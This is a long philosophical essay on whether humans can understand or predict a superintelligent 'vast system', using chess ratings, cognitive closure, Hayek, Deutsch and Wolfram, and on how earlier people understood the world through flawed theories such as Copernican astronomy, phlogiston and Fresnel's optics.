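steven0461 (2012), in *Event Horizon Thesis*, gives a short argument for Vinge's side. Anyone who could always predict what a superintelligence would do would be a superintelligence too. We are not superintelligences, so we can't always predict what one will do. As steven0461 points out, this doesn't rule out every prediction. If people know what a superintelligence is trying to achieve, they can predict that it will probably succeed, even if they have no idea how.

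Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, used the example of a beginner watching Garry Kasparov play chess in 2008 to show that a weaker mind can sometimes predict the result of a stronger mind's choices without predicting the choices themselves. If the beginner could predict each of Kasparov's moves, she could play those moves herself and would be as good as he is. She can't, but she can still predict that he will beat a weaker grandmaster. Similarly, a visitor whose friend drives her to the airport may be unable to predict a single turn but still be confident that they will get there.

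Chess players have a formula for such forecasts, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. Each player has a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is D points above her opponent's, her expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. A lead of 400 points gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. The stronger player should therefore score about 91 points in a hundred games, for example with 85 wins, 12 draws and 3 losses. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 800 gives 0.99.

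An observer needs only the two ratings to make this forecast. She can make it for players who have never met, without knowing how a knight moves. In the middle of a game, the stronger player may have thirty or forty legal moves, and the formula doesn't help predict which one that player will choose.

The observer's forecast of the result relies on more than her guesses about the moves, as another of Yudkowsky's examples shows. Suppose she gives each legal move a probability, and her probabilities are calibrated, so that moves she rates at 10 per cent occur about one time in ten. If the expert is replaced by a device that picks moves at random according to those probabilities, her guesses about single moves will be as reliable as before, but the device will lose badly to any strong player. When she predicted that the expert would win, she was relying on the expert's moves to suit the position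 and one another, which her guesses left out.

This observer has a fair idea of why the stronger player usually wins, and she can say how the expected score would change against a better opponent. But if someone asks why the bishop has just retreated, she can say only that the move probably helps the player to win, which is true of almost every good move and so doesn't explain this one. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's puzzles understood more, because they could say what a bishop move provoked.

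A person who predicts that the vast system will keep its circuits cool is taking the intentional stance, which means she treats the system as having an aim and being good at achieving it. Her prediction may be extremely reliable, but she can't infer from it whether the system will put its new radiators at the pole or at the equator, since either might work.

### If nobody knows the aim

The chess forecast works because everyone already knows what the players want. In one variant of chess, players must capture whenever they can, and the first to lose all their pieces wins. Someone who thought she was watching ordinary chess would think the best players were terrible, and if she used their ratings to predict who would get checkmated, her predictions would be worthless.

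Dan Clemmensen and Hanson debated this question, among others, in an email thread in July 1998. Clemmensen claimed that nobody could assign a probability to any physically possible action of a superintelligence. Hanson replied that Clemmensen probably couldn't think how to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but that this didn't mean nobody else could. He offered his own paper with mathematical predictions about life after such minds arrive. Clemmensen thought the paper was well reasoned but objected that its assumptions about a superintelligence's structure and motives, though reasonable, were unsupported.

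Clemmensen's objection to the paper is better than his general claim. Nearly any goal the vast system might have requires working circuits, so people can expect it to secure energy and get rid of heat whether it is proving theorems or composing music. These predictions apply to almost every such machine, which makes them useful but also uninformative. To predict what this one will do with its energy, people have to find out what it is for.

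Knowing the aim may not be enough either. Bostrom thought a superintelligence could plausibly have the sole purpose of turning as much matter as possible into park benches, though he found it hard to see why anybody would build one. People who knew that purpose could predict the result very well, because they can recognise a bench. They would do much worse with a machine whose purpose was to maximise total pleasure, because, as Bostrom noted, it might be hard to work out which arrangement of matter would achieve this. They could predict that the machine would probably succeed, but not picture the outcome or tell when the machine had achieved it.

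An observer can sometimes work out an aim from results. Anyone who watches enough games of the losing variant will notice that the winners have no pieces left. This may be much harder if the system needs ten thousand years to achieve its aim, or if the aim involves a concept the observer doesn't have.

### Minds with closed doors

Dogs will never understand prime numbers. *Are there "mysteries" that will forever baffle us?* (Boudry, 2017) describes how the "new mysterians", who include Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor and Steven Pinker, argue that some problems must be beyond people too, because the human brain is also an animal's brain.

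Colin McGinn made the most systematic case. In 1989 he defined a mind as cognitively closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property or theory. Closure depends on the kind of mind, so people may be able to grasp a theory that monkeys cannot. McGinn imagines a mind that can form ideas only by copying and combining what it has perceived. It could never form the concept of a particle too small to perceive, even though such particles would still exist.

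McGinn thinks that people are in this position with respect to consciousness. In his view, some property of the brain explains, in an entirely natural way, why it produces experiences. But introspection shows people only their experiences and nothing about the brain. The senses show them the brain only as an object in space, where no experience is visible. Scientists can infer things they can't see, as they did with atoms, but he argues that inferences from observations of the brain will only introduce more things of the same physical sort. If he is right, people have no way to discover the property that explains consciousness.

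McGinn wants to show that people could never represent the true theory, but Vlerick and Boudry (2017) object in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* that his arguments show at most that people would find it impossible to take in. Physicists can calculate with helium's six-dimensional wave function, for example, although nobody can picture it.

This is a good reply to McGinn, but it doesn't help the engineer much. The complete description she already has is a correct representation of the vast system, yet she can't grasp it. Under Vlerick and Boudry's distinction, people can have a true theory of something without ever understanding it.

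In another paper, however, Boudry and Vlerick argue that scientists can extend their intuitive understanding as well, by combining different mental mechanisms in ways that have no fixed limit. They see no good reason to suspect "an outer wall of human comprehension". Boudry (2023) also distinguishes bare brains from brains supported by tools and other people. A mathematician can do long division on paper that she couldn't do in her head, and diagrams, computers and colleagues extend her abilities much further. Boudry therefore challenges the mysterians to show, for every problem they call a mystery, that no possible combination of such aids would bring people any closer to solving it.

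No mysterian could meet this challenge, because the proof would have to cover aids that nobody has invented. The challenge is a fair reply to someone who is certain that people will never explain consciousness, but it doesn't show that people will. The mysterians' view still has defenders, and *Human cognitive closure and mysterianism* (2017) answers the philosopher Uriah Kriegel's objections to it. The dog remains their best evidence, but it is open to Hanson's criticism, because dogs can't write down part of an idea and return to it later.

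### Can a mind explain something more complex than itself?

In his 1952 book *The Sensory Order*, the economist Friedrich Hayek claimed that no "apparatus of classification" can explain anything more complex than itself, a limit he thought applied to every mind. The blog post *but our brain can’t understand the picture* quotes this claim.

A sorting machine illustrates Hayek's reasoning. Suppose the machine sorts objects by twenty properties, each of which an object either has or lacks. It must be able to respond in 2²⁰ (1,048,576) different ways. Each object has only one combination of the properties, but the machine must be able to handle every combination, so it must be more complex than the objects it sorts. Hayek thought that explaining is a kind of sorting. On this view, a brain would have to be more complex than any brain it fully explained, so it could never fully explain itself.

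A simple mathematical argument supports part of this. A memory with n bits has 2ⁿ possible states, so it can't have a different state for each of the 2ⁿ⁺¹ states of a system with one more bit. The human brain has perhaps 10¹⁴ connections between its cells, and the vast system has around 10⁴⁵ bits. To hold the system's state, the brain would have to store about 10³¹ bits in each connection.

But people don't need to hold a thing's complete state in mind to explain it. Hayek distinguished explaining something in detail from explaining the principle on which it works, and he accepted that people can do the second for things much more complex than themselves. Darwin's theory explains how species evolve, although it doesn't predict which species will exist in a million years. Hayek's limit therefore applies to the vast system's complete description, and it doesn't rule out a short account of how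 the system makes its decisions.

According to the post, Hayek saw the mind's inability to explain itself as a more general form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem. The theorem shows that if a set of axioms is consistent, can be listed by a computer and is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, then some arithmetical truths can't be proved from it. The similarity to Hayek's claim is rather loose, because the theorem is about proof, and people explain many things without proving them.

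### Limits that apply to the stronger mind too

In *Physical limits of inference*, the physicist David Wolpert (2007) proved limits on prediction that hold whatever the laws of physics are. No device inside a universe can predict everything correctly, even if that universe has no chance or chaos.

Suppose two machines each answer yes or no. The first has to predict the second's answer, and the second has to give the opposite of the first's. If the first says yes, the second has to say no to succeed, which makes the first wrong. The same happens if the first says no. However good the machines are, they can't both succeed.

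This kind of limit on prediction doesn't depend on which mind is cleverer, and it need not be a limit on understanding. Suppose the vast system has to announce in advance whether the engineer will raise her hand, and she has decided to do the opposite of whatever it announces. The announcement will be wrong even if the system knows everything about her brain. Yet the system may understand her perfectly well, and she understands why it fails.

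In his 2022 essay *What Can We Know About That Which We Cannot Even Imagine?*, Wolpert asks whether some ideas are as far beyond people as the idea of a question is beyond a paramecium, a single-celled pond creature. The paramecium therefore can't wonder what it fails to understand. People use language and mathematics to think beyond their natural abilities, but human mathematics grew out of human language and consists of finite strings of symbols. Wolpert suspects that both are severely limited in ways that people can't notice from within.

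Nobody can give an example of something that people cannot imagine, so the suspicion is hard to test. Wolpert seems right to present much of his essay as questions.

### Computing a thought and grasping it

David Deutsch, one of the founders of the theory of quantum computing, argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people are universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. Once creatures can guess at explanations and criticise them, he argues, a superior mind could have no kind of explaining that they lack. He thinks that if parts of the world were forever beyond reason, the world would be no different from one ruled by magic.

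He also points out that a simple general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that a more powerful one can, if it has enough time and memory. If thinking is computation, a superhuman mind can differ from ours only in speed and memory, and people can increase both with technology.

The fact about computers is correct, and a person with a pencil can also follow a program. Suppose the engineer works through the vast system's program by hand, at one operation a second. If the system performs 5 × 10⁴⁰ operations a second, like the recalculated Zeus, she will need about 1.6 × 10³³ years to work through one second of its activity. If she lived that long and had enough paper, she would compute whatever the system thought in that second, but would she understand it?

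She need not have understood any of it. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980 by imagining a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rule book in English. Chinese speakers pass in questions, and he follows the rules so well that his written answers seem to come from another Chinese speaker. But he doesn't know what the questions or answers mean. Searle used the example to argue that computers don't understand language either. His critics replied that the whole room, including the rule book, might understand Chinese even though the man does not. Both sides can agree that the man doesn't understand Chinese, and the engineer with her paper is in the same position.

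Being able to compute something therefore doesn't imply being able to understand it. A better answer for Deutsch is that the engineer copied out the program when she should have asked for the explanation. If the vast system understands why it chose the pole, it has an explanation that it could teach her, as Cantor taught other mathematicians about infinite sets, and she could take a year over each page.

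This works for any explanation that she can learn a piece at a time. But suppose the system compared sites on four hundred measures, and the importance of each measure depended on all the others. She could write down how each of the 79,800 pairs of measures interacts, but to see why the pole came out ahead, she would still need to consider all the measures together or find a summary. A summary may exist. Strong chess players see a king and the pawns around it as one familiar unit, where a beginner sees separate pieces. If the measures fall into a few such units, the engineer can learn them. If they don't, writing more down won't help, although a mind that could hold all four hundred measures at once might easily see the reason.

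Deutsch would say that she should then enlarge her own memory. She might have to enlarge it a great deal. In Kelly's interview, Vinge said that a person who became a million or a billion times bigger would resemble her present self about as much as she now resembles the fertilised egg she came from. If this enlarged creature understood the system, Deutsch's claim would be true in the sense that a human being had become something that understood it, but this would not show that anyone like us could understand it.

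### What if we had bigger brains?

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (May 2025), Wolfram puts the human brain at about 100 billion neurons and a cat's at around 100 million. People can put words together into sentences and cats apparently can't, so he asks what might become possible with 100 trillion neurons.

He begins by distinguishing brains from computers in general. In his view, almost any system above a low threshold can perform computations as sophisticated as any other's, so a bigger brain would gain no fundamental computing ability. But brains have to reduce a huge amount of sensory information to a few decisions, and they seldom have time to work through every step. He thinks most processes in the world are computationally irreducible, but that each contains endless "pockets" of reducibility, regularities that let a brain jump ahead to the answer. He thinks of a concept as marking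 one of these pockets. The concept "rock", for example, saves us from describing each lump of stone from scratch.

Human languages have about 30,000 common words each. Artificial neural networks can easily contain millions of patterns that look like concepts, most of which have no name in any language. Wolfram expects a bigger brain to handle more concepts and to hold more of them in mind at once. An adult human can hold perhaps five to seven items in working memory, which is one reason people can't run programs in their heads.

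Wolfram's evidence on whether people could understand these extra concepts is mixed. In over forty years of designing a computer language, he has watched people learn to use functions that operate on other functions, which at first seemed hopelessly abstract. They usually spent months or years getting used to particular cases before they saw the general idea, and they could move up only one level of abstraction at a time. He says such ideas now require education but not a bigger brain. However, most people still find combinators almost impenetrable after more than a century. Combinators can express any program, including addition, without variables or any familiar concept. Wolfram suspects that no brain-like system of any size could understand them.

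He also reports that most higher abstractions no longer seem different in kind once he understands them. This is encouraging, but it covers only the abstractions he managed to understand.

Wolfram thinks a bigger brain could give us rough explanations of its thoughts, like those an adult gives a five-year-old. We might also miss most of what it said, like a dog that hears people discussing philosophy and recognises only an occasional "sit" or "fetch". These cases differ because the child can grow up to understand more, while the dog will never learn philosophy. Wolfram doesn't say which we should expect, and the answer probably varies by concept.

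One advantage of a bigger brain would be knowing more subjects. Someone might need to know both relativity theory and biology to notice that an idea from one applies to the other. Wolfram points out that people could once hope to learn the basics of much of human knowledge, but there is now far too much for anyone to do so.

### What a group can understand

Hanson argued in 1998 that although each person can handle only so much complexity, humanity as a whole has no such limit, and that groups already understand things that no one person does. In the email discussion involving Finney and colleagues, Damien Sullivan mentioned having heard that no single person can fully understand a Boeing 747 or Microsoft Excel. He thought that large companies were already superhuman in this way. A chief executive has an ordinary mind but bases her decisions on more work than any one person could do, which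 makes a company rather like the superhuman with good intuition that Vinge described.

Suppose an airline asks Boeing what would happen if one of a 747's engines failed during take-off on a wet runway. Specialists in engines, wings and brakes can each work out part of the answer and pass it on, and the company can then explain what the aircraft would do and why. It can also say what would change on a dry runway. If understanding consists largely of abilities like these, Boeing may understand the 747 even if none of its engineers does.

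The specialists succeed because the aircraft divides into parts that affect one another in fairly simple ways. Brake engineers need to know the aircraft's weight and speed, but not how air cools the turbine blades. Somebody also has to know which specialists to ask. Suppose one engineer knows that the vast system expects a busy year near its pole, and another knows that it puts radiators wherever it expects heat. Together they have the explanation of its choice, but if they never talk, it would be odd to say that they understand the choice as a group. Once they talk, each of them understands it, and the group has no understanding that its members lack.

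The classification of finite simple groups, in mathematics, is harder to reduce to what individuals understand. These groups are the building blocks of the finite systems that mathematicians use to describe symmetry. Around a hundred mathematicians listed them and proved the list complete, in a proof of well over 10,000 pages. They did most of the work between the 1950s and the 1980s and closed the last known gap in 2004. Hardly anyone has mastered the whole proof. Experts can explain the overall plan and the parts they worked on, and can direct a colleague to someone who knows the rest.

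Some of those experts have worried that this understanding could disappear as they retire and die, and a team has spent decades writing a shorter and better organised proof. The printed pages will survive, so the worry makes sense only if the group's understanding is more than those pages. The understanding depends on people who can still answer questions about the proof and see how its parts fit together.

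A group can also carry out every step of a system's thinking without understanding it. Eight billion people could run the vast system's program between them, but each would know only her own operations, and nobody could explain why the system had chosen the pole. A smaller team that studied the system's forecasts, heat and building sites could do much better, provided that the system's decisions, like the aircraft, divided into parts that a few people could understand and explain to one another.

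## Did people with less accurate theories understand the world?

Even a team that divided the work well might understand only part of the vast system. Someone who thinks the equations are enough can reply that nobody has ever understood more than part of anything. In 1650 astronomers didn't know what makes the Sun shine or how far away the stars are, but it would be strange to say that they understood nothing about the sky. Written out in full, the reply is an argument:

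1. People in earlier ages described the world less accurately and less fully than we do.
2. They understood some of it all the same.
3. So a description can give people some understanding of a thing even if it is inaccurate or leaves a lot out.
4. We have a partial, abstract description of the vast system.
5. So we understand some of the vast system.

The argument needs a further premise, that our description of the vast system shares whatever feature of the earlier theories let people understand things. Without that premise the conclusion doesn't follow, just as the fact that some mushrooms are safe to eat doesn't make the next one you find safe. Some philosophers also doubt that people whose theories were false understood the world at all.

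### Copernicus's circle

In *Understanding and The Facts* (2007), the philosopher Catherine Elgin defends the claim that people with less accurate theories did understand the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her main example. Copernicus held that the Earth travels round the Sun in a circle, and Kepler replaced the circle with an ellipse. A later version of the example, which Ross (2021) discusses in *The Truth About Better Understanding?*, adds Newton, who allowed for gravitational attraction and made the ellipse irregular. Since Einstein, astronomers have described only how the Earth and the Sun move relative to each other, and no longer say that the Earth moves round the Sun in any absolute sense.

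Elgin thinks each of these theories let people understand the planets better than the one before. But the central claims of the earlier ones were false, and nobody thinks the present theory is the final truth. If understanding is factive, it seems that Copernicus, Kepler and Newton didn't understand how the planets move, and perhaps we don't either.

Jonathan Kvanvig holds that a person can understand a subject despite some false beliefs about minor points, but only if her central beliefs about it are true. This explains why a detailed, consistent delusion about the planets would not count as understanding them. It also fits how people take back claims to understand, as when a student gets a bad grade and says she only thought she understood the subject. Elgin can also exclude delusions, because she requires a person's commitments to be grounded in fact and to respond to evidence (abstract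 for *Models in Scientific Understanding*).

On Kvanvig's view, it is unclear whether Copernicus understood the planets, because the answer depends on which of Copernicus's beliefs was central. He understood something if it was that the Earth goes round the Sun, but not if it was that the Earth's path is a circle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that defenders of views like Kvanvig's still have to explain what makes a belief central. It would also be odd if Copernicus failed to understand the planets because he thought the Earth's orbit was a circle, since the orbit is only about 0.014 per cent narrower in one direction than in the other. That makes it much closer to a perfect circle than the Earth is to a perfect sphere.

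Some of the disagreement is about whether an approximate truth counts as true. Elgin (2021) treats every statement as either true or false, so an approximate truth is strictly false. Someone who wants to keep the link between understanding and truth could say that Copernicus understood the orbit through the true belief that it is roughly circular. But Ross points out that this won't work for every theory. The claim that the Sun goes round a motionless Earth isn't even roughly true, yet astronomers who believed it had probably improved on people who explained everything in the sky by the will of the gods.

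Ross keeps the link between understanding and truth in a different way. Suppose a stranger tells a London bartender that he is from Helsinki, when he is really from neighbouring Espoo. The bartender now has a false belief, but he has also learned that the man is Finnish and used to cold winters. He would probably have learned less if the stranger had said "Espoo". Similarly, astronomers who put the Earth at the centre came to believe that many bodies in the sky follow regular paths and obey mechanical laws. Ross thinks these true beliefs account for all of the improvement in the astronomers' understanding.

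Ross tests the idea on another of Elgin's examples, a child who learns that humans descended from apes. Strictly speaking, humans and the other great apes descended from a common ancestor that was not an ape. He compares two children who both know that humans had non-human ancestors, have a lot in common with apes and changed gradually over time. Somebody then tells one of them that humans descended from apes, and she infers nothing else from it. Ross sees no reason to say that she now understands evolution better than the other child.

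He seems right about the children, but their case is unusual because they already have every true belief that the false one would have given them. In astronomy, the false part of a theory often lets the astronomer make predictions that their other beliefs could not support. Without Copernicus's circles, the claim that the planets go round the Sun by some route is not enough to calculate where Mars will be next week. Still, Elgin and Ross both think that people with false theories could understand something, which is enough for the argument from earlier ages.

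The question here is about understanding the world, not just a theory. Carter and Gordon observe in *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief* that most high-school students have some understanding of Ptolemy's universe, which has the Earth at its centre. But this is understanding of a theory, like that of Dellsén's historian of phlogiston.

### Burning without oxygen

De Regt and Gijsbers (2017), in *How false theories can yield genuine understanding*, propose a looser standard, under which a theory can provide understanding without being true if it is useful to scientists, for example by leading them to correct predictions and new experiments. Phlogiston theory is one of the best cases for this standard.

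Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that everything that burns contains a substance called phlogiston and releases it as it burns. They thought a candle in a closed jar goes out because the air can take up only so much phlogiston. They also thought that metals contain phlogiston, and that a metal that loses it in a fire turns into a powder, which they called a calx. Charcoal burns away almost completely, so they reasoned that it must be rich in phlogiston and that heating a calx with charcoal should put the phlogiston back and restore the metal. Heating a calx with charcoal does restore the metal. In the early 1780s Joseph Priestley, who suspected that hydrogen was phlogiston, heated the calx of lead in hydrogen. The hydrogen disappeared and the calx turned into lead, as he had hoped.

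Phlogiston does not exist. Things that burn combine with oxygen from the air, and charcoal and hydrogen restore a metal by removing the oxygen from its calx. The theory's most obvious difficulty was weight. 100 grams of tin turns into about 127 grams of calx, although the theory held that the tin loses phlogiston in the process.

The phlogiston theory did well for some time. *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* reports that even the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who believes Lavoisier's evidence defeated the theory, grants that at first neither it nor Lavoisier's theory clearly fitted the facts better. He thinks phlogiston chemists failed only when they had to deal with new evidence in the 1780s.

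The example fits de Regt and Gijsbers's view, since Priestley could predict how a calx would behave by thinking about phlogiston. It fits Ross's view equally well. If we replace "gives off phlogiston" with "takes up oxygen", most of the explanations still work, because the chemists were right that burning and the making of a calx are the same kind of process, and that charcoal reverses the second. Where the replacement makes a real difference, as it does with weight, the theory was of little use. So its usefulness seems to have depended on what it got right. Ross also mentions a more cautious view, that such theories give people practical know-how about experiments, or merely a precursor to understanding.

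Usefulness alone would be a very low standard, since a sailor can use a tide table for decades without knowing why there are tides. In other work, De Regt adds that scientists must also find the theory intelligible. Priestley plainly found his theory intelligible, whereas a sailor can use the table without understanding any theory of tides.

### How wrong is a flat Earth?

In *The Relativity of Wrong* (1989), Asimov answers a student who wrote to him that people in every century have thought they understood the universe and have been wrong. Asimov asks how wrong they were, and whether they were always equally wrong.

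Asimov takes the shape of the Earth as his example. Over one mile, a flat surface doesn't drop below a level line at all, while the surface of a ball the size of the Earth drops about 8 inches. Because the Earth bulges at the equator, the true drop varies from place to place, and Asimov gives a range of 7.973 to 8.027 inches. (Modern measurements give about 7.97 to 8.05.) In 1958 a satellite showed that the bulge is slightly bigger south of the equator, which changes the drop by millionths of an inch.

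The flat-Earth theory was wrong by 8 inches over a mile, and the round-Earth theory by a few hundredths of an inch. Asimov thinks this explains why people believed for so long that the Earth was flat, and why it is silly to call both theories equally wrong. A builder can safely ignore the flat-Earth error, but a navigator can't, because the surface's drop below a level line grows with the square of the distance, to about 67 feet over 10 miles and 6,700 feet over 100.

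Astronomers' errors shrank in a similar way. In the early 1600s Kepler fitted a circular orbit to Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars. It gave the planet's direction to within about 2 arcminutes (sixtieths of a degree), but it put Mars at the wrong distance from the Sun. When he corrected the distances, the directions were wrong by up to 8 arcminutes, about a quarter of the width of the full Moon. Ptolemy could have ignored an error of that size because his observations were no better. Tycho's were accurate to an arcminute or two, so Kepler gave up the circle. He later wrote that those 8 arcminutes had shown the way to a reform of all astronomy.

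Newton's theory left a much smaller error. The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun creeps slowly round the Sun, by about 575 arcseconds a century, and an arcsecond is a sixtieth of an arcminute. The pull of the other planets accounts for about 532 of them. In the second half of the nineteenth century astronomers looked for something to explain the remaining 43, including an undiscovered planet, and found nothing. In 1915 Einstein calculated that the orbit should turn by an extra angle of

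6πGM/(c²a(1 − e²))

on each trip round the Sun, where M is the Sun's mass, a is the planet's average distance (half the length of its orbit) and e measures how far the orbit departs from a circle. For Mercury this comes to 0.1035 arcseconds. Mercury goes round 415 times in a century, which makes 43. At that rate the error takes about 1,100 years to become as large as the one that troubled Kepler.

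Asimov concludes that old theories are "not so much wrong as incomplete." This is true of many of their numbers, but it understates how much the ideas behind the numbers changed. Newton treated gravity as a force that the Sun exerts across empty space. In Einstein's theory there is no such force, and Mercury follows the straightest possible path through spacetime, which the Sun curves. The two theories differ by only 43 arcseconds a century in their predictions for Mercury, but they differ almost completely about what gravity is. Asimov notices something similar about the flat Earth. Its surface differs from a round Earth's by only 8 inches in a mile, but it must either go on for ever or have an edge, while a round Earth's surface does neither.

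We can therefore use a theory's numerical error to judge how far to trust its forecasts, but we need to know what else its users could do with the theory to judge how much they understood.

### Eclipses in Babylon and Ionia

Some of the best forecasters in the ancient world could explain very little, a point the philosopher Stephen Toulmin emphasized. According to Science 2.0, *The Fabric of the Heavens*, his history of astronomy with June Goodfield, describes how Babylonian astronomers kept careful records and were good at mathematics, so they could make excellent predictions, but couldn't explain why the predictions worked. The Greeks were obsessed with explaining things but were, for a long time, rather bad at predicting them.

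The Babylonians discovered that eclipses tend to repeat after 223 lunar months, a little over 18 years. Their best figure for the average length of a lunar month was right to within about a second. They found these figures by looking for patterns in their records, and they read eclipses as signs from the gods.

Toulmin contrasted them particularly with the philosophers of Ionia, on the coast of what is now Turkey. In the sixth century BC, Anaximander held that the Sun is a fire that we see through a hole in a huge wheel, and that an eclipse happens when something blocks the hole. About a hundred years later, Anaxagoras correctly explained that solar eclipses happen when the Moon passes in front of the Sun, and lunar eclipses when the Earth's shadow falls on the Moon. Neither could have predicted the date of the next eclipse.

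Anyone who understands Anaxagoras's explanation of lunar eclipses can work out that a person standing on the Moon during one would see the Earth cover the Sun. A Babylonian astronomer could not work this out from a list of eclipse dates, however accurate. Anaxagoras therefore had a better understanding of why eclipses happen, even though the Babylonian could predict them more accurately.

But explaining things is easy if nobody checks the explanations. Anaximander's wheel would have satisfied a curious listener as well as Anaxagoras's shadow, but it was wrong. Later Greek astronomers needed the Babylonians' records to find out which explanations were good. They used Babylonian observations and numbers in geometrical models, which let them both explain an eclipse and calculate its date.

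Copernicus's theory shows that people can understand more without predicting any better. Astronomical tables based on it were not consistently more accurate than those based on Ptolemy's theory. But it explained why Mars sometimes seems to stop and move backwards for a few weeks. The Earth is overtaking Mars, which seems to move backwards just as a slower car does when you pass it on the motorway. Ptolemy had produced this effect by giving each planet its own small circle, but his theory didn't explain why the motions of those circles were all synchronised with the Sun.

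Someone who had learned Copernicus's theory could also answer questions that had nothing to do with the tables. For example, she could work out that the Earth, seen from Mars, would stay near the Sun and appear only in the evening or before dawn, as Venus does to us. Mars is about 1.52 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is, so if both orbits were perfect circles centred on the Sun, the Earth would never appear more than about 41 degrees from the Sun. The true limit is about 47 degrees, because Mars's orbit is off-centre. Her answer would be somewhat inaccurate, but she would obviously understand something about the planets.

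### Fresnel's equations

Sometimes a theory's explanation turns out to be wrong and its mathematics lasts. So the mathematics can be part of what people understand, as well as a tool for forecasting.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* describes an argument much like the one in Asimov's letter. On this argument, scientists have abandoned one successful theory after another, so they will probably abandon our best theories too, and we shouldn't believe them. In 1989 John Worrall replied that when scientists replace a theory, they keep its successful predictions and often its structure too, meaning the relations its equations describe, while changing their minds about what the related things are.

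His example is the reflection of light. In the 1820s the French physicist Augustin Fresnel worked out how much of the light that hits a piece of glass bounces off. Let i be the angle at which the light arrives and r the angle at which it continues inside the glass, both taken from a line at right angles to the surface. If the light vibrates parallel to the surface, the fraction reflected is

sin²(i − r)/sin²(i + r)

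If it vibrates at right angles to that, the fraction is

tan²(i − r)/tan²(i + r)

When light hits ordinary glass at 45 degrees, the angle of refraction r is about 28 degrees, so the glass reflects 9.2 per cent of the light that vibrates parallel to the surface and 0.85 per cent of the rest. For the same reason, most of the glare from a wet road vibrates parallel to the road, and polarising sunglasses block it.

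Fresnel thought that light was a vibration in the ether, an elastic solid that filled all of space. No such solid exists, but he was right about how reflection depends on the angle at which light hits a surface. James Clerk Maxwell later treated light as waves of electricity and magnetism, and physicists can derive Fresnel's two formulas for reflection from Maxwell's theory.

Wright (2017) argues in *Fresnel's Laws, ceteris paribus* that neither Maxwell nor his followers gave up the ether before Einstein's work of 1905, although philosophers often tell this story as though Maxwell had. If so, this arguably helps Worrall, since the formulas survived two changes of picture, from an elastic ether to an electromagnetic one and then to no ether at all. Wright also says that Fresnel's laws apply only in particular circumstances, and that philosophers who rely on them have to take this into account.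 For example, the simple formulas no longer hold when a very intense laser beam alters the glass it passes through.

Fresnel's case is encouraging for someone who has the vast system's equations but no idea what it is like to be the system, because her formulas for heat and delay might well survive any change in what people think the system is. But a formula can last a long time without explaining anything. The Babylonians' 18-year cycle has survived every change in astronomy for more than two thousand years. Astronomers still use it to group and number eclipses, but no one could learn from it that lunar eclipses involve a shadow.

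### Leaving something out

The earlier theories were mistaken, while our theory of the vast system may be true as far as it goes, which seems to be an advantage. A philosopher might deny that Copernicus understood the planets because he got the shape of their orbits wrong. That philosopher couldn't make the same objection to an engineer who knows the shortest time a signal can take to cross the planet.

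Leaving out details can even help people understand. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that scientists ought to ignore many details, because too much information hides the patterns they are looking for. In her abstract, she says that even an omniscient God would do well to use simplified models if she wanted to understand the patterns in flowing water. Linda Zagzebski makes a similar point, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. The rule for how fast things fall near the Earth ignores the gravity of everything else in the universe, and for most purposes it gives us more understanding than the far more complicated truth would.

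These models leave out things that hardly affect the answer, but the general description of the vast system leaves out its reasons, which we need to understand why it chose the pole.

The omission also makes the description hard to improve. Copernicus's theory made definite enough predictions about Mars that Kepler could find an error of 8 arcminutes in a version of it, then look for an orbit that fitted better. The vast system's decisions could never reveal such an error in the engineer's formulas for heat and delay, because the formulas are compatible with every decision that a machine of that size could physically make.

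A rough theory of its choices would be much more like Copernicus's theory. Suppose she proposes that the system always builds where it expects the most heat, and the next ten sites are close to the hottest places but never on them. Her theory is false, but she now knows that something else affects the choice, perhaps the cost of moving materials, and roughly how much. This false theory would help her understand the system's decisions far more than any of the true formulas could.

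### Aristotle on anger

The historical argument is about planets, tin and light, none of which think. It would be more convincing if it showed that people with inaccurate theories had understood minds.

They often did. Aristotle believed that people think and feel with their hearts, and that the brain cools the blood. In *On the Soul* he says that a student of nature would define anger as a boiling of the blood around the heart, while someone more interested in reasons would define it as a desire to hurt a person in return for a hurt. Elsewhere he adds that people get angry when they think someone has slighted them and had no right to. He was wrong about the blood, but the rest of his account would still help anyone understand an angry neighbour and guess that an apology might help.

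Aristotle was wrong about the body but largely right about what anger is for, which supports the claim that people with very inaccurate theories could understand something. His case doesn't support the conclusion about the vast system, because we know almost nothing about that system's reasons. Our physics of it may be excellent, but Aristotle understood anger without accurate knowledge of that kind.

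Aristotle had also been angry himself. We can't tell from his example whether he would have understood anger so well if he had only observed it in others.

People closed the gaps in their earlier theories with things that somebody could eventually write down and teach to others. Kepler needed better observations and a different curve, and the chemists needed a new gas and an accurate balance. None of them had to imagine what it is like to be the thing they studied, and physics went on improving after physicists stopped insisting that they picture the atom. If Nagel is right about bats, it may be impossible to describe what it is like to think the vast system's thoughts to someone who can't have them. The history of astronomy therefore gives us no reason to expect that a better theory will let us imagine those thoughts, or to think that we need to, since the astronomers' success never depended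 on imagining such things.

### How later people might judge us

Asimov's correspondent would say that our descendants will find our theories as wrong as we find those of the Greeks. Our descendants may well think we understood less of the vast system than we supposed. They might have a detailed theory of how it makes decisions and think we knew a lot about its cooling but little about those decisions. They might even conclude that "thought" and "plan" describe such a machine as badly as "phlogiston" describes burning, and that we were asking about things that don't exist.

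People in the future probably wouldn't find us equally wrong about everything. We have good reason to expect our calculation of how long a signal takes to cross the planet to survive, as Fresnel's formulas did, perhaps with a small correction. Our guesses about what the system wants are more likely to be discarded, like Anaximander's wheel. People before us usually couldn't tell which of their beliefs would last. Copernicus couldn't have known that astronomers would drop his circles but keep his moving Earth. We are slightly better off, because we can already see that the formulas for heat and delay contain nothing about the system's reasons.

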